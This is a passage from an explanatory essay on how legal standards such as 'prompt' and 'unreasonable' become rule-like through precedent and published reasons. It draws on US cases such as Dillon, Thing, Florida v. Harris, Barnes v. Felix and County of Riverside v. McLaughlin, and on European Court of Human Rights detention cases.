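# Precedent, Published Reasons and the Gradual Conversion of Legal Standards into Rules

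## What are rules, standards, precedents and published reasons?

Legal commands can be standards or rules. A *standard* leaves the decider to judge each case against a general purpose. A law that entitles an arrested person to a "prompt" hearing before a judge is a standard, and its purpose is that nobody should sit in a cell for long on the word of the police alone. A *rule* fixes in advance which fact matters and what result follows. A law that requires the hearing within 48 hours is a rule, and the fact that matters is the number of hours since the arrest. A court applying the "prompt" standard might find 30 hours too slow in an ordinary week and 60 hours acceptable after a flood, whereas a delay of 49 hours would violate the 48-hour rule even after a flood.

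Constitutions protect many rights through vaguely worded standards. As courts decide cases under these standards, publish their reasons and treat earlier decisions as binding, the vague words take on rule-like content over decades. Legal scholars call this *rulification*. The vocabulary for describing it comes mostly from common-law systems, which descend from England's and treat judges' decisions as a source of law.

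### The scale from standard to rule

Schlag (1985), in *Rules and Standards*, treated every legal command as an if-then sentence with a trigger and a response. A rule's trigger is a fact, such as a number on a clock or a speedometer, while a standard's trigger, such as "reasonable", calls for evaluation. Sullivan (1992), in *The Justices of Rules and Standards*, distinguished the two by what the decider has to do. A rule requires the decider to give a set response once certain "delimited triggering facts" are present, while a standard requires the decider to apply the principle or policy behind the law.

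Most real laws fall between a pure rule and a pure standard. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, an introduction to legal reasoning, illustrates this with instructions to drivers. "Speed Limit 55" is plainly a rule and "Drive prudently" is plainly a standard, but "Slow Down for Children" and "Lights on at Dusk" are harder to place. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, sees no benefit in determining exactly where standards end and rules begin, because the two words only indicate directions on a scale of specificity.

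Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, objects that a vague test for vagueness does not help anyone write or apply a law. Clermont would instead ask whether a command consists of yes-or-no conditions or calls for a judgment of degree. That distinction is cleaner and may well serve drafters better. But the scale from rule to standard has an advantage for tracking a word like "prompt" through a century of cases, because it can show small changes.

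### What each form costs

Rules are usually said to make decisions more predictable and easier to reach, while standards fit individual cases better. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, credits rules with two virtues: they restrain officials who might otherwise decide on improper grounds, and they let people know in advance what officials will do. The drawback is imprecision, which Kennedy illustrates with the age of majority. If lawmakers set the age at 21 to protect people too immature to make binding contracts, the rule excludes some mature twenty-year-olds and admits some immature adults. Lawmakers who choose the rule accept those errors because they expect officials to make worse ones if they assess each person's maturity directly.

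Sullivan adds that rules save effort, because deciders don't have to apply the same background principle to the same sort of facts again and again. The legal economist Louis Kaplow based his comparison of rules and standards on how often similar cases recur. Schlag described the common habit of assigning one set of virtues to rules and another to standards, but warned that rules bring uncertainty too, since no rule settles which situations it covers. For example, somebody must decide when an arrest began before applying the 48-hour limit.

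The choice between a rule and a standard also distributes power. As Schauer explains, a standard gives discretion to whoever applies it and postpones decisions that a rule would settle now. For a few years, Montana replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way, which let police officers and traffic judges decide what speed that meant. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, cites research that found more confrontations between drivers and police and a great many contested tickets. Montana's Supreme Court eventually held the phrase too vague to support criminal penalties.

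Criminal sentencing in the US federal courts moved in the opposite direction. Judges once had wide freedom within very broad statutory limits, but in 1984 Congress set up a commission to write detailed guidelines. In *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law*, Covey (2016) reviews the results. One study found that the expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 17 percent to 11 percent in the guidelines' early years. Other studies found that racial disparities grew. Covey concludes that the supposed virtues of each form are partly illusory and that rules and standards tend to converge in practice. The findings seem to support a milder conclusion, that the guidelines narrowed the spread between judges without guaranteeing fairer sentences.

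A little vagueness can also be useful, Shiffrin (2010) argues in *Inducing Moral Deliberation*, because people who face a standard have to think about what they owe each other. Her argument opposes the received view that the flexibility of standards comes at the expense of clear notice to the public.

### The constitutional words

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people "against unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows judges to issue warrants only on "probable cause". The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth, adopted after the Civil War, imposes the same limit on the states. Due process means, at its core, fair procedure, with notice of what the government intends and a chance to answer. The text does not specify which searches are unreasonable or how much process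 is due.

The US Constitution's drafters could also write rules when they wanted to. The document requires two witnesses to the same overt act for a treason conviction, and it requires a president to be at least 35.

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets, uses similar phrases. Article 5 requires that a person arrested on suspicion of a crime be "brought promptly before a judge". Article 6 guarantees a "fair and public hearing within a reasonable time". Article 8 protects private life, the home and correspondence, and permits interference only where it is "necessary in a democratic society" and meets some further conditions.

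South Africa's constitution combines a standard and a rule in one sentence. The police must bring an arrested person to court "as soon as reasonably possible", which is the standard, and within 48 hours at the latest, which is the rule. The limit is extended if it expires outside court hours. Schauer attributes this precision to apartheid, which left the drafters with little reason to trust the discretion of police officers, prosecutors and judges who had mostly served the old regime. The US Supreme Court arrived at the same 48-hour figure through a 1991 decision on arrests without a warrant.

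### Precedent

A *precedent* is a past decision that later deciders must or should follow in relevantly similar cases. *Stare decisis*, Latin for standing by what a court has decided, is the practice of following precedent. Schauer distinguishes following precedent from learning from experience. A cook who likes an egg boiled for six minutes will boil the next one for six minutes because that time works, not because the earlier choice has authority. A judge follows a precedent because of where it came from, even if the judge thinks it was wrong.

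How this works depends on a hierarchy of courts. In an invented state, Marlow, the constitution promises a "prompt hearing" to anyone whose car the police impound. Marlow's trial courts hear witnesses and establish facts. Its court of appeals corrects their legal errors, and its supreme court's rulings are final. The police impound a taxi belonging to a driver named Ames and hold the hearing nine days later. The supreme court rules for Ames, writing that nine days is too long when the owner needs the car to earn a living.

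*Vertical stare decisis* is the duty of lower courts to follow higher ones. A month later, a courier named Bell, who has waited ten days, comes before a trial judge who thinks ten days is reasonable for an understaffed police department. The judge must still follow the higher court and rule for Bell. Most organisations with a chain of command work this way.

*Horizontal stare decisis* is a court's practice of following its own earlier decisions. (Schauer uses "stare decisis" only for this practice, but many lawyers also use it for lower courts following higher ones.) Suppose that six years after Ames's case, most of the judges who decided it have retired and their successors think the decision was a mistake. A plumber named Cole, who waited nine days for the return of a work van, should normally still win. Schauer admits that this is stranger than a lower court following a higher one. Nobody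 expects a scientist to repeat a predecessor's conclusion simply because the predecessor reached it. The two main arguments for the practice are that people plan their affairs around settled law and that courts could not get through their work if every old question were open in every new case.

The *holding* of a case is the legal ruling that, applied to the facts, produces the result. In Ames's case it is roughly that a nine-day wait is not prompt when the owner's living depends on the car. *Dicta* are remarks the court did not need for that result. Suppose the court added that a hearing the next morning would always be soon enough. The case did not involve a next-morning hearing, so the remark is a dictum and later courts may depart from it. The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest, because any reason a court gives applies to more than the case it decides. Schauer also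 notes that a lawyer who asks a lower court to disregard a higher court's plain words as dicta usually loses.

To *distinguish* a precedent is to decline to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Dunn owns a vintage convertible and drives it only in summer. The police impound it in January and hold a hearing nine days later. The court of appeals can accept everything in the Ames decision and still rule against Dunn because his income never depended on the car. Schauer gives an example from New York, where the courts had refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Decades later, one of the men who killed Rasputin sued the broadcaster CBS over a television film that portrayed him. CBS asked the court to dismiss the suit on that principle. The court refused, reasoning that the killing had no direct connection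 with the money he wanted.

*Overruling* is a court's declaration that an earlier decision is no longer law. Suppose that, twenty years after Ames's case, Marlow's supreme court finds that the police have been handing cars back to dangerous drivers because they cannot arrange hearings in time. The court could then overrule the Ames decision. The trial judge who disagreed with that decision in Bell's case did not have this power. Even a supreme court needs more than the belief that its predecessors erred, since otherwise its own precedents would not bind it. The US Supreme Court asks for a "special justification". Its most famous overruling came in 1954, when *Brown v. Board of Education* rejected the doctrine that racially separate public facilities could be constitutional if they were equal. England's highest court did not allow itself to overrule its own decisions until 1966.

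### Settled lines of decisions in civil-law systems

Civil-law systems, which descend from Roman law and rest on comprehensive codes, treat precedent differently. Article 5 of the French Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide cases, so one judgment does not formally bind the next court. Authority comes instead from *jurisprudence constante*, a settled line of decisions that answer a question the same way. Louisiana, whose private law has French and Spanish roots, also uses the doctrine. Its supreme court explained in *Doerr v. Mobil Oil* (2000) that a single decision does not bind, but that a uniform series with the same reasoning has considerable persuasive force.

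The gap is narrower in practice than in theory, and there are exceptions. A German statute makes the decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court binding on all other German courts. The Strasbourg court has no formal duty to follow its own judgments but departs from them only for good reason. The timing still differs, since Ames's case changes the law of Marlow on the day of the decision, whereas under *jurisprudence constante* authority builds up as courts repeat the same ruling.

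### The published opinion

To follow a decision, a later court must know what the earlier court decided and, in most cases, why. It learns both from the judicial *opinion*. According to Schauer, a typical opinion sets out the facts, how the case reached the court, the questions in dispute, the relevant law, how that law applies to the facts, and the result. American appellate courts normally issue one opinion for the majority. A judge who agrees may add a concurring opinion, and one who disagrees may write a dissent. British judges have traditionally each written their own opinion, so lawyers must work out which reasons a majority shared.

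Courts write full opinions for only a small share of their decisions. In the term that began in October 2006, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts. Trial judges rule on most motions and objections in a word or two, and busy appeals courts dispose of many cases with no opinion or with an "unpublished" one meant only for the parties.

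The minority of opinions that are published are widely read. The losing side reads them for grounds to appeal, lawyers use them to advise clients on whether a dispute is worth taking to court, and later judges use them to decide the next case. Some opinions reach much further. For example, police officers across the United States recite warnings about the rights to silence and a lawyer that come nearly word for word from the Supreme Court's opinion in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966).

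An opinion justifies the result, but it may not record how the judge reached it. Schauer reports that many lawyers believe judges often sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards. A *faithful* reason is one that influenced the decision. Later courts work from the published text, which may not reveal on its own whether a reason was faithful.

An *AI enforcer* would be an AI system with authority to decide whether someone has violated a right or a procedural guarantee, and to order a remedy. It would have to apply words like "prompt" and "unreasonable" to one case after another, possibly very many of them. Could its decisions accumulate into precedent that the people subject to them can check and contest?

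## How does deciding cases turn a standard into a rule?

When Marlow's supreme court ruled for Ames, it established that nine days is too long to be "prompt" for somebody who drives for a living. A ruling on a four-day wait would settle another point. After thirty such rulings, a lawyer could probably tell a client how long the police may hold a car before a hearing, although no legislature ever picked a number. Standards turn into rules slowly in this way, and more quickly when a court deliberately writes a test.

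### One decision at a time

Coenen illustrates the slow route with a sign at an amusement park. "Must be at least five feet tall to ride" is a rule, and a hundred decisions about who is five feet tall would add almost nothing to it. "Must be mature enough to ride" is a standard, and most decisions about who is mature enough would add something to it.

At first, a reader of the sign can predict only the extreme cases. A newborn may not ride, and a calm middle-aged adult may. Then one decider turns away a twelve-year-old, and another admits a thirteen-year-old who is otherwise much like the first child. If both decisions bind later deciders, the reader now knows that being a teenager counts in favour of a rider and that being twelve or younger counts against. A third decision holds that anyone caught cutting in line is too immature to ride, even if everything else is in their favour. The reader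 can now write down a rule like "teenagers may ride unless they cut in line", though nobody has enacted it or changed the sign. Later cases will add clauses and exceptions.

Coenen credits this account to another legal scholar, Mark Rosen. *Multiple Authoritative Interpreters of Quasi-Constitutional Federal Law* (Rosen 2000), an article about tribal courts, says that a standard "almost always becomes increasingly rule-like" as courts apply it, because every case involves particular facts. *Modeling Constitutional Doctrine* (Rosen 2005) calls the decided cases "showcases" of what the standard concretely requires.

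Schauer described a similar narrowing in 1985, using the example of the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection of the laws. Nearly every law treats some people differently from others, so the bare text could apply to almost any law. Over the years, courts limited the kinds of unequal treatment they examine seriously. A judge who reads the clause today has far fewer options than the text alone would allow.

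Steven Calabresi and Gary Lawson have argued that judges are wrong to insist on rules where the US Constitution prescribes a standard. Coenen replies that a word such as "unreasonable" only states a standard, without specifying how judges should apply it. He also cites James Madison, who expected new laws to remain somewhat obscure until debate and decided cases had settled their meaning. Coenen's reading of the text seems right, though it leaves open whether a particular rule is a good one.

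### How much a single opinion settles

How many later cases a decision settles depends largely on the reasons the judge gives. Coenen imagines a thirteen-year-old, Suzie Q, whom a judge finds mature enough to ride at a theme park. If the judge writes that she may ride because, and only because, she is a teenager, the opinion answers the question for nearly every rider aged thirteen or over. If the judge instead lets her ride because of a combination of her age, size, demeanour and experience of theme parks, children very like her will probably be allowed to ride too, but nobody can tell how similar they must be.

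Coenen distinguishes *fact-specific* reasoning, in which the judge considers many details of the case, from specific guidance, from which later deciders know exactly what to do. The two often conflict. If a court penalises a driver solely for exceeding 90 miles per hour, it ignores the weather, the traffic and the driver's skill, but it creates a precise rule. If the court weighs the speed together with everything else about the driving, other drivers learn little except that unreasonable driving is illegal, which they already knew. Such an opinion settles little because the next case will differ in some of those details, and the opinion gives no way of telling which differences matter.

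Even the second kind of opinion settles one case, since a child identical to Suzie Q must be allowed on. But a judge who writes such opinions makes the standard more specific very slowly, while a judge who writes the first kind can make most of it specific in an afternoon. Scholars have built formal models to work out exactly what a past decision commits a later decision-maker to.

### Tests that courts adopt on purpose

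Judges sometimes convert a standard into a rule deliberately, before many cases have accumulated. Schauer (2005) focused on this kind of conversion in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*. He observed that people who apply standards surprisingly often import rules from elsewhere, restrict their own freedom to decide, or fill the gaps with "three- and four-part tests".

Two common devices are less than a complete rule. A *presumption* sets a result that holds unless someone shows a good reason against it. Marlow's court might announce that a wait of more than seven days is too long unless the police can justify it. A *safe harbour* guarantees that conduct on one side of a line is lawful and leaves conduct on the other side undecided. The court might announce that a hearing within two days is always prompt, and continue to judge longer waits one by one.

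Real courts do much the same. American police must give the *Miranda* warnings before a "custodial interrogation", and the US Supreme Court has left lower courts to decide much of what counts as custody. One federal appeals court has ruled that questioning travellers at the border about whether they may enter the country never counts. Another required warnings whenever officers isolated a prisoner from other inmates and asked about conduct outside the prison, until the Supreme Court rejected that test in 2012. *Constitutional Calcification*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, calls tests of this kind "decision rules", which courts create to enforce the Constitution, and distinguishes them from the propositions of the Constitution itself.

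California's law on people who witness accidents went from a rule to a standard and back to a rule within about 25 years, and the court explained its reasons at each step. In September 1964 a car killed a child, Erin Dillon, as she crossed a road in Sacramento County. Her mother and her sister Cheryl sued the driver for the shock of seeing it. At the time, a witness could recover damages only if she had been in the "zone of danger", close enough for the car to have hit her too. The trial judge dismissed the mother's claim but let Cheryl's continue, because she had stood a few yards nearer and might have been inside the zone.

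In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), a majority of the California Supreme Court wrote that the case exposed the "hopeless artificiality" of the zone-of-danger rule. The court replaced the rule with a standard under which a careless driver would owe compensation to witnesses whose injury the driver should reasonably have foreseen. The majority declined to define that group in advance. It listed three considerations for later courts to weigh and expected those courts to set the boundary case by case.

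Justice Burke dissented. Stevens (2020) recounts in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* that he asked a long series of questions the majority had not answered, such as how near the witness must be and how soon the emotional injury must appear. He complained that trial courts could not avoid those questions as easily as his colleagues had. His complaint rests on the rule of law, the ideal that people should be able to predict how officials will treat them without studying the officials' characters. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues from that ideal that courts have a duty to always state a general norm in their opinions. Stevens disagrees, and argues that the rule of law can sometimes favour setting a precedent while offering only an open collection of reasons. In her view, judges do not always know what general norm they have applied, or how to put it into words.

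The California Supreme Court returned to the subject 21 years later, in *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989). In December 1980 a car had struck a boy named John Thing. His mother, Maria, was nearby but neither saw nor heard the collision. A daughter told her about it, and she ran to the road, where she found her son bloody and unconscious and believed he was dead. The majority turned the earlier considerations into requirements that a witness without physical injuries must meet.

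| | *Dillon* (1968): considerations to weigh | *Thing* (1989): requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Near the accident or some distance away | Present at the scene when it happens |
| Perception | Saw or heard it directly, or learned of it afterwards | Aware at the time that it is injuring the victim |
| Relationship | Close, distant or none | Closely related to the victim |
| Distress | Shock that led to physical injury | Distress beyond what a disinterested witness would feel |

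Maria Thing had been close by and was the victim's mother, so two of the three considerations from 1968 counted in her favour. She lost under the new requirements because she had not been aware of the collision as it happened. The majority accepted results like this for the sake of certainty. It pointed out that before 1989, injured people, drivers and insurers could often learn whether a driver was liable only through a lawsuit. The new test is still not a pure rule, because someone has to decide who counts as "closely related".

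The slow route probably did produce rules in California, which the state supreme court then unsettled. The court itself thought that route had failed. It wrote that later decisions had created more uncertainty, and that liability had spread in "ever widening circles" to people who were not at the scene. If that is accurate, it counts against Rosen's claim that standards almost always become more rule-like. But the same opinion contains evidence for the claim. The trial judge had dismissed Maria Thing's suit because she did not perceive the accident as it happened, and the majority agreed that earlier decisions under *Dillon* compelled that ruling. It seems lower courts had already turned one of the considerations into a requirement. The appeals court revived her suit only after reading a 1985 decision of the state supreme court as relaxing that requirement. The supreme court also had some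 reason to describe the existing law as confused, because it was about to impose a rule.

### Tightening and loosening

A lower court may usually make a higher court's standard more specific, but it usually may not turn a higher court's rule into a standard. Coenen derives this difference from vertical stare decisis. Suppose the owners of the amusement park require riders to be at least five feet tall. An attendant who measures riders with their shoes on has answered a question the owners left open, but one who admits a child because she is nearly five feet tall and can handle the ride has let in someone the owners excluded.

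Lower courts often loosen rules, as Coenen acknowledges, and they may relax rules that they made themselves. But a judge who softens a higher court's rule has to explain how an apparently absolute command left room for exceptions. Adding detail to a standard requires no such explanation, because the detail comes from deciding the case.

The difference is less clear than it looks in the example. Suppose the law forbids unreasonable driving, and a lower court rules that any speed over 70 miles per hour is unreasonable. A doctor who drives at 85 to reach an emergency now breaks the law, although a judge who weighed all the circumstances might well have excused her. The lower court has changed the result in her case, much as the lenient attendant did. Whether it has disobeyed the higher court depends on whether that court meant the standard as a starting point for others to develop or as an order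 to weigh all the circumstances in every case.

The court at the top of a hierarchy can loosen its own rules, and the US Supreme Court did so with a rule about railway crossings. The rule came from *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), in which a train had killed a driver whose view of the track was obstructed. Juries normally decided whether a driver had taken reasonable care, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the answer clear enough for the Court to settle. He wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise tell whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look.

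Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the Court heard an Illinois truck driver's claim. Standing boxcars had hidden the main track from him. He stopped, looked and listened from his seat, heard nothing and drove on, and a train hit him. The lower courts followed *Goodman* and refused to send his claim to a jury. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that getting out to look is an unusual precaution, often useless, and can be dangerous because a train may arrive while the driver is climbing back in. Holmes had taken a precaution that might have made sense at one crossing and required it at many others where it did not make sense. The lower courts had to apply his rule until the Supreme Court limited *Goodman* in this case and gave the question of reasonable care back to juries.

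### Orders not to make rules

A higher court that wants its standard to remain a standard can tell lower courts to apply it case by case and forbid them to build rules under it. Such an order is an *anti-rulification rule*. Coenen calls a standard "mandatory" if it comes with this order and "permissive" if it doesn't. The meaning of custody under *Miranda* is one of his examples of a permissive standard.

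His main example of a mandatory one concerns a police dog. The Fourth Amendment allows the police to search a vehicle if they have probable cause, which the US Supreme Court has defined as a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence. The Florida Supreme Court had to decide whether a dog's reaction to the smell of drugs provides probable cause. It was troubled that drug dogs had no uniform certification and that the police kept poor records of the dogs' mistakes. It therefore ruled that prosecutors must produce the dog's training and certification records, an explanation of those records, records of the dog's performance in the field, and evidence about the handler's experience.

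In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It objected to a "strict evidentiary checklist" under which one missing document could defeat the prosecution, even if other evidence strongly supported the dog's reliability. The Court said judges should ask whether all the facts, viewed with common sense, would make a reasonably prudent person expect the search to find contraband or evidence of a crime.

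A second refusal came twelve years later, in a case about a police shooting. In 2016 a police officer, Roberto Felix, stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway outside Houston over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move away, Felix jumped onto its doorsill. Two seconds later he fired the first of two shots, and Barnes died. Under the "moment-of-threat" rule, courts in that part of the country considered only whether the officer was in danger at the moment that led him to shoot. The trial court and the appeals court therefore looked at just those two seconds. They concluded that an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, and they ruled for Felix.

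The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). It held that whether force is reasonable depends on the "totality of the circumstances", which a court cannot assess while wearing "chronological blinders". Earlier events can help either side, because they can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or harmless. The Court declined to decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger should count, so it left open how much Felix's jump onto the doorsill mattered.

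Neither opinion makes it entirely clear how much it forbids. Coenen advises higher courts to distinguish the objection that a particular rule is bad from the objection that any rule would be bad. In *Harris* the U.S. Supreme Court mixed the two, criticising the idea of a checklist but also complaining that this one gave too much weight to field records. In *Barnes* the Court wrote that no rule excluding earlier events is acceptable, which condemns only one family of rules. But it also repeated an older remark that the law on police force contains no "easy-to-apply legal test", which sounds like a wider ban. It is therefore unclear whether a lower court may now presume that force is reasonable if the officer gave a clear warning and had time to wait for an answer. Coenen thinks lower courts should assume that they may make rules until the Supreme Court plainly forbids it. If a lower court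 guesses wrong, its rule is at least likely to attract the Supreme Court's attention and produce a clearer answer.

### For and against the bans

The best argument for an anti-rulification rule is that it keeps results close to the purpose of the law. It protects the doctor on her way to the emergency and lets a judge rely on a well-trained dog whose field records are missing. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a dispute over a court order to stop infringing a patent, the US Supreme Court faulted both lower courts for treating a standard as a rule. The trial court had relied on broad principles that would rule out such orders in too many cases, and the appeals court had applied a general rule that made them too easy to get.

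Closer fit can strengthen or weaken people's rights. *Harris* made it easier for the police to justify a search. But in a 2012 case about flooded land, the same sort of order helped a property owner by removing a lower court's rule that temporary flooding could never require compensation from the government. *Barnes* gave a dead man's mother another chance to argue her case.

The bans also shift power from appeals courts to trial judges. An appeals court that may make rules under a standard can direct every trial judge below it, but one barred from doing so can do little more than affirm or reverse each decision on the record of that case. Coenen thinks this shift can be sensible where the answer depends on details that the trial judge has seen firsthand.

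Requiring lower courts to take each case on its own also hurts the higher court. If lower courts may experiment, some will adopt rules, others will decline, and their opinions will explain why. The higher court can learn from those opinions when it returns to the subject. The Florida judges had investigated a problem with drug dogs across the whole state. Judges who must take each case on its own have less reason to look for such patterns.

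The bans also reduce consistency, although they can appear to improve it because every court in the country uses the same words. Coenen calls this "norm uniformity". But those words may be so open that judges decide similar cases differently, in which case the law lacks "outcome uniformity". A state whose highest court adopted a firm rule would at least treat its own residents alike.

Forbidding rules can also make published reasons less honest. Coenen imagines a judge who hears many drug-dog cases and comes to trust dogs certified by one agency and distrust those certified by another. The judge can write this rule down if the law allows rules, but otherwise has a strong reason to keep quiet about it and describe each decision as a weighing of all the circumstances. A defendant then cannot challenge the rule, because it doesn't appear in the opinion. Coenen doesn't try to measure how often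 judges do this, and he treats the danger as one consideration among several. But it looks like the most serious objection to forbidding rules for anyone who wants to check decisions by reading the reasons.

Coenen calls his view of the bans on rules "qualifiedly negative" and recommends that the Supreme Court use them sparingly, partly because he thinks they are less modest than they look. Judges who like to decide one case at a time often prefer standards, but a ban on rules settles a question of method for every lower court.

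### Must the bans fail?

Decisions under a standard accumulate even when a court bans rules, and Coenen asks whether this makes such bans futile. The only certain way to stop these decisions from turning the standard into rules would be to keep them from becoming precedents. Coenen raises the possibility, without recommending it, that a higher court could in theory do this by requiring unpublished opinions in every case under a given standard, since such opinions carry little or no weight in later cases.

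He answers that a ban can slow the process even if it cannot stop it. A judge under a ban is less likely to write that Suzie Q may ride because she is a teenager and more likely to write that, all things considered, she seems mature. Each case then settles a smaller point, and the standard may stay open-ended for years.

There is some evidence that lower courts heed the Supreme Court's criticism of fixed rules. In 1999 a federal appeals court refused to hold that the police must always corroborate the statements behind a search warrant, partly because the Supreme Court had criticised fixed rules for probable cause. After the 2012 flooding case, another court refused to hold that a single flood can never require compensation. The Supreme Court had not considered either proposed rule, so the judges evidently took its earlier words as an instruction about method. Coenen concedes that such courts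 may have cited the instruction to defend results they already favoured.

*Barnes* is a less encouraging example, because a judge had to follow a rule made by lower courts that he thought was wrong. In the 1980s the Supreme Court had told courts to judge police force by the totality of the circumstances, a standard that was supposed to resist rules. A federal appeals court wrote in 2014 that it had "narrowed that test" for deadly force, and its moment-of-threat rule survived until 2025. Judge Higginbotham wrote the appeals court's opinion in favour of Felix because circuit precedent left him no choice. In a separate opinion he argued that the rule contradicted the Supreme Court, and said that without it he would have found the shooting unreasonable.

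Higher courts also find it hard to follow their own advice. In *Harris*, after condemning Florida's checklist, the Supreme Court wrote that a dog's good performance in a certification or training programme can be enough reason to trust its alert. If prosecutors prove that the dog performs reliably in controlled tests and the defendant does not contest the proof, the court should find probable cause. Kit Kinports, a legal scholar, read this as a sweeping rule that the Court had made itself, a presumption in favour of any dog with a genuine certificate or recent training. Bans on fixed rules seem to slow rule-making in the lower courts, while the court that issued them keeps adding detail each time it explains a result. Coenen points out that this puts a trial judge in an awkward position when the next dog comes from a new and highly reputable training agency. Treating the agency's certificate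 as decisive looks like applying the kind of fixed rule *Harris* forbids, but giving it less weight undervalues evidence that the Court told judges to trust.

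## How did "unreasonable searches" and "due process" acquire their rules?

Drug dog cases are a small part of Fourth Amendment law. Over the past sixty years the US Supreme Court has also decided how long the police may hold somebody before a judge reviews the arrest, whether they need a warrant for a phone's location records, and when they may search an arrested driver's car. Under the guarantee of due process, it has decided what sort of hearing people get before the government takes away a benefit or a job, and how much a jury may award to punish a company. All these lines of cases began with a few open-ended words, but some produced much firmer rules than others.

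### From "promptly" to 48 hours

In March 1971, police in Dade County, Florida, arrested two men named Pugh and Henderson. Prosecutors charged them by "information", a document they could file without a judge reviewing the evidence. Pugh could not get bail because one charge carried a possible life sentence, and Henderson could not raise a $4,500 bond. Their only chances to ask a judge whether there was good reason to hold them were a special hearing after 30 days and arraignment, where defendants answer the charges. Arraignment often came a month or more after arrest.

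In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge or magistrate must decide whether there is probable cause, either before an arrest or "promptly" after it. A police officer's own judgment is enough to make the arrest and hold the suspect while the police complete the paperwork. By then, the suspect can no longer escape or commit new crimes, so there is little reason to do without a judge. The Court did not define "promptly". It rejected a lower court's demand for a full hearing with lawyers and witnesses, and encouraged the states to experiment with ways of fitting the review into their own procedures.

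Lower courts then disagreed for 16 years about what the word allowed. Three federal appeals courts required the review as soon as the police finished booking the suspect. A fourth let states combine it with other early hearings. Riverside County, California, combined it with arraignment, which took place within two days, excluding weekends and holidays. Someone arrested late in the week could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. Donald McLaughlin, a prisoner in the county jail, sued in 1987. The trial judge ordered the county to provide the review within 36 hours, and the appeals court agreed because processing an arrest took no longer than that.

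The U.S. Supreme Court divided five to four in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that the vague standard "simply has not provided sufficient guidance". It had produced a run of lawsuits in which federal judges ended up overseeing local jails. Her solution was a line at 48 hours, and the line works differently on each side:

- If a county provides the review within 48 hours, nobody can challenge its system as a whole. An individual can still win by proving that the delay was unreasonable, for example because the police were looking for evidence to justify the arrest or held the suspect out of ill will.
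- After 48 hours, the government has to prove that an emergency or some other extraordinary circumstance caused the delay. A weekend is not an excuse, and neither is the time it takes to combine several hearings.

A county that provides a probable cause determination within 48 hours of a warrantless arrest is generally protected from challenge, while a longer delay is presumed unreasonable. Riverside's practice failed this test because someone arrested on a Thursday might wait until Monday.

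Justice Antonin Scalia thought the law on this question was settled by 1791, when the Fourth Amendment took effect. A person who made an arrest had to take the suspect to a magistrate "as soon as he reasonably can", and administrative convenience did not excuse a delay. On the evidence from other courts, Scalia concluded that nobody needed more than 24 hours. He wrote that he did not know how the majority had arrived at 48. The majority explained why it wanted a limit and why 24 hours would force many counties to hire more police officers and magistrates, but its reasons would have supported 44 or 52 hours about equally well.

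*McLaughlin* left open what a court should do for someone held too long before a judge reviewed the arrest. In *Powell v. Nevada* (1994), the Supreme Court applied the 48-hour limit to a man whose case was still on appeal when it decided *McLaughlin*, but it did not decide whether prosecutors could use a statement he had made during the delay.

### Four days in Strasbourg

Scalia mentioned that British law at the time let the police hold terrorism suspects for seven days without charging them or taking them to court. The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled on an earlier version of that law in *Brogan and Others v. United Kingdom* (1988). The police in Northern Ireland had arrested four men, held them for periods ranging from four days and six hours to almost six days and 17 hours, and released them all without charge. The men relied on the word "promptly" in Article 5(3) of the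 European Convention. The court accepted that terrorism cases could justify somewhat longer detention, but it held that even the shortest period was too long. It relied partly on the French text, which has equal authority and uses *aussitôt*, literally "immediately".

The *Brogan* judgment set no maximum, and the United Kingdom kept its seven-day power by declaring that an emergency exempted it from the requirement. But in later cases the Strasbourg court treated the shortest detention in *Brogan* as the maximum. By *Oral and Atabay v. Turkey* (2009), it was treating any period over four days as too long on its face. It has also found violations in shorter detentions. In *Gutsanovi v. Bulgaria* (2013), it ruled that a little over three days was too long to hold a politician suspected of non-violent crimes, because nothing had prevented an earlier hearing.

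Physical distance can excuse a much longer wait. In *Medvedyev and Others v. France* (2010), the French navy seized a ship near Cape Verde on suspicion of drug smuggling and took 13 days to bring it to Brest. The court found no breach of Article 5(3) because the crew could not have reached a judge sooner. The Strasbourg rule therefore resembles the American one, with an upper limit, a narrow exception and some room for judgment about shorter delays. But the American majority chose its number in a single opinion, whereas the Strasbourg number came from the facts of one case and became firmer as later judges repeated it.

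### A phone's location

Before judges can ask whether a search was reasonable, they have to decide whether there was a search. For a long time they mainly asked whether officers had physically intruded on somebody's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), federal agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public phone booth and listened to a man placing bets. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Courts still use the test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion, under which the police conduct a search if they invade privacy that a person expects and that society accepts as reasonable to expect.

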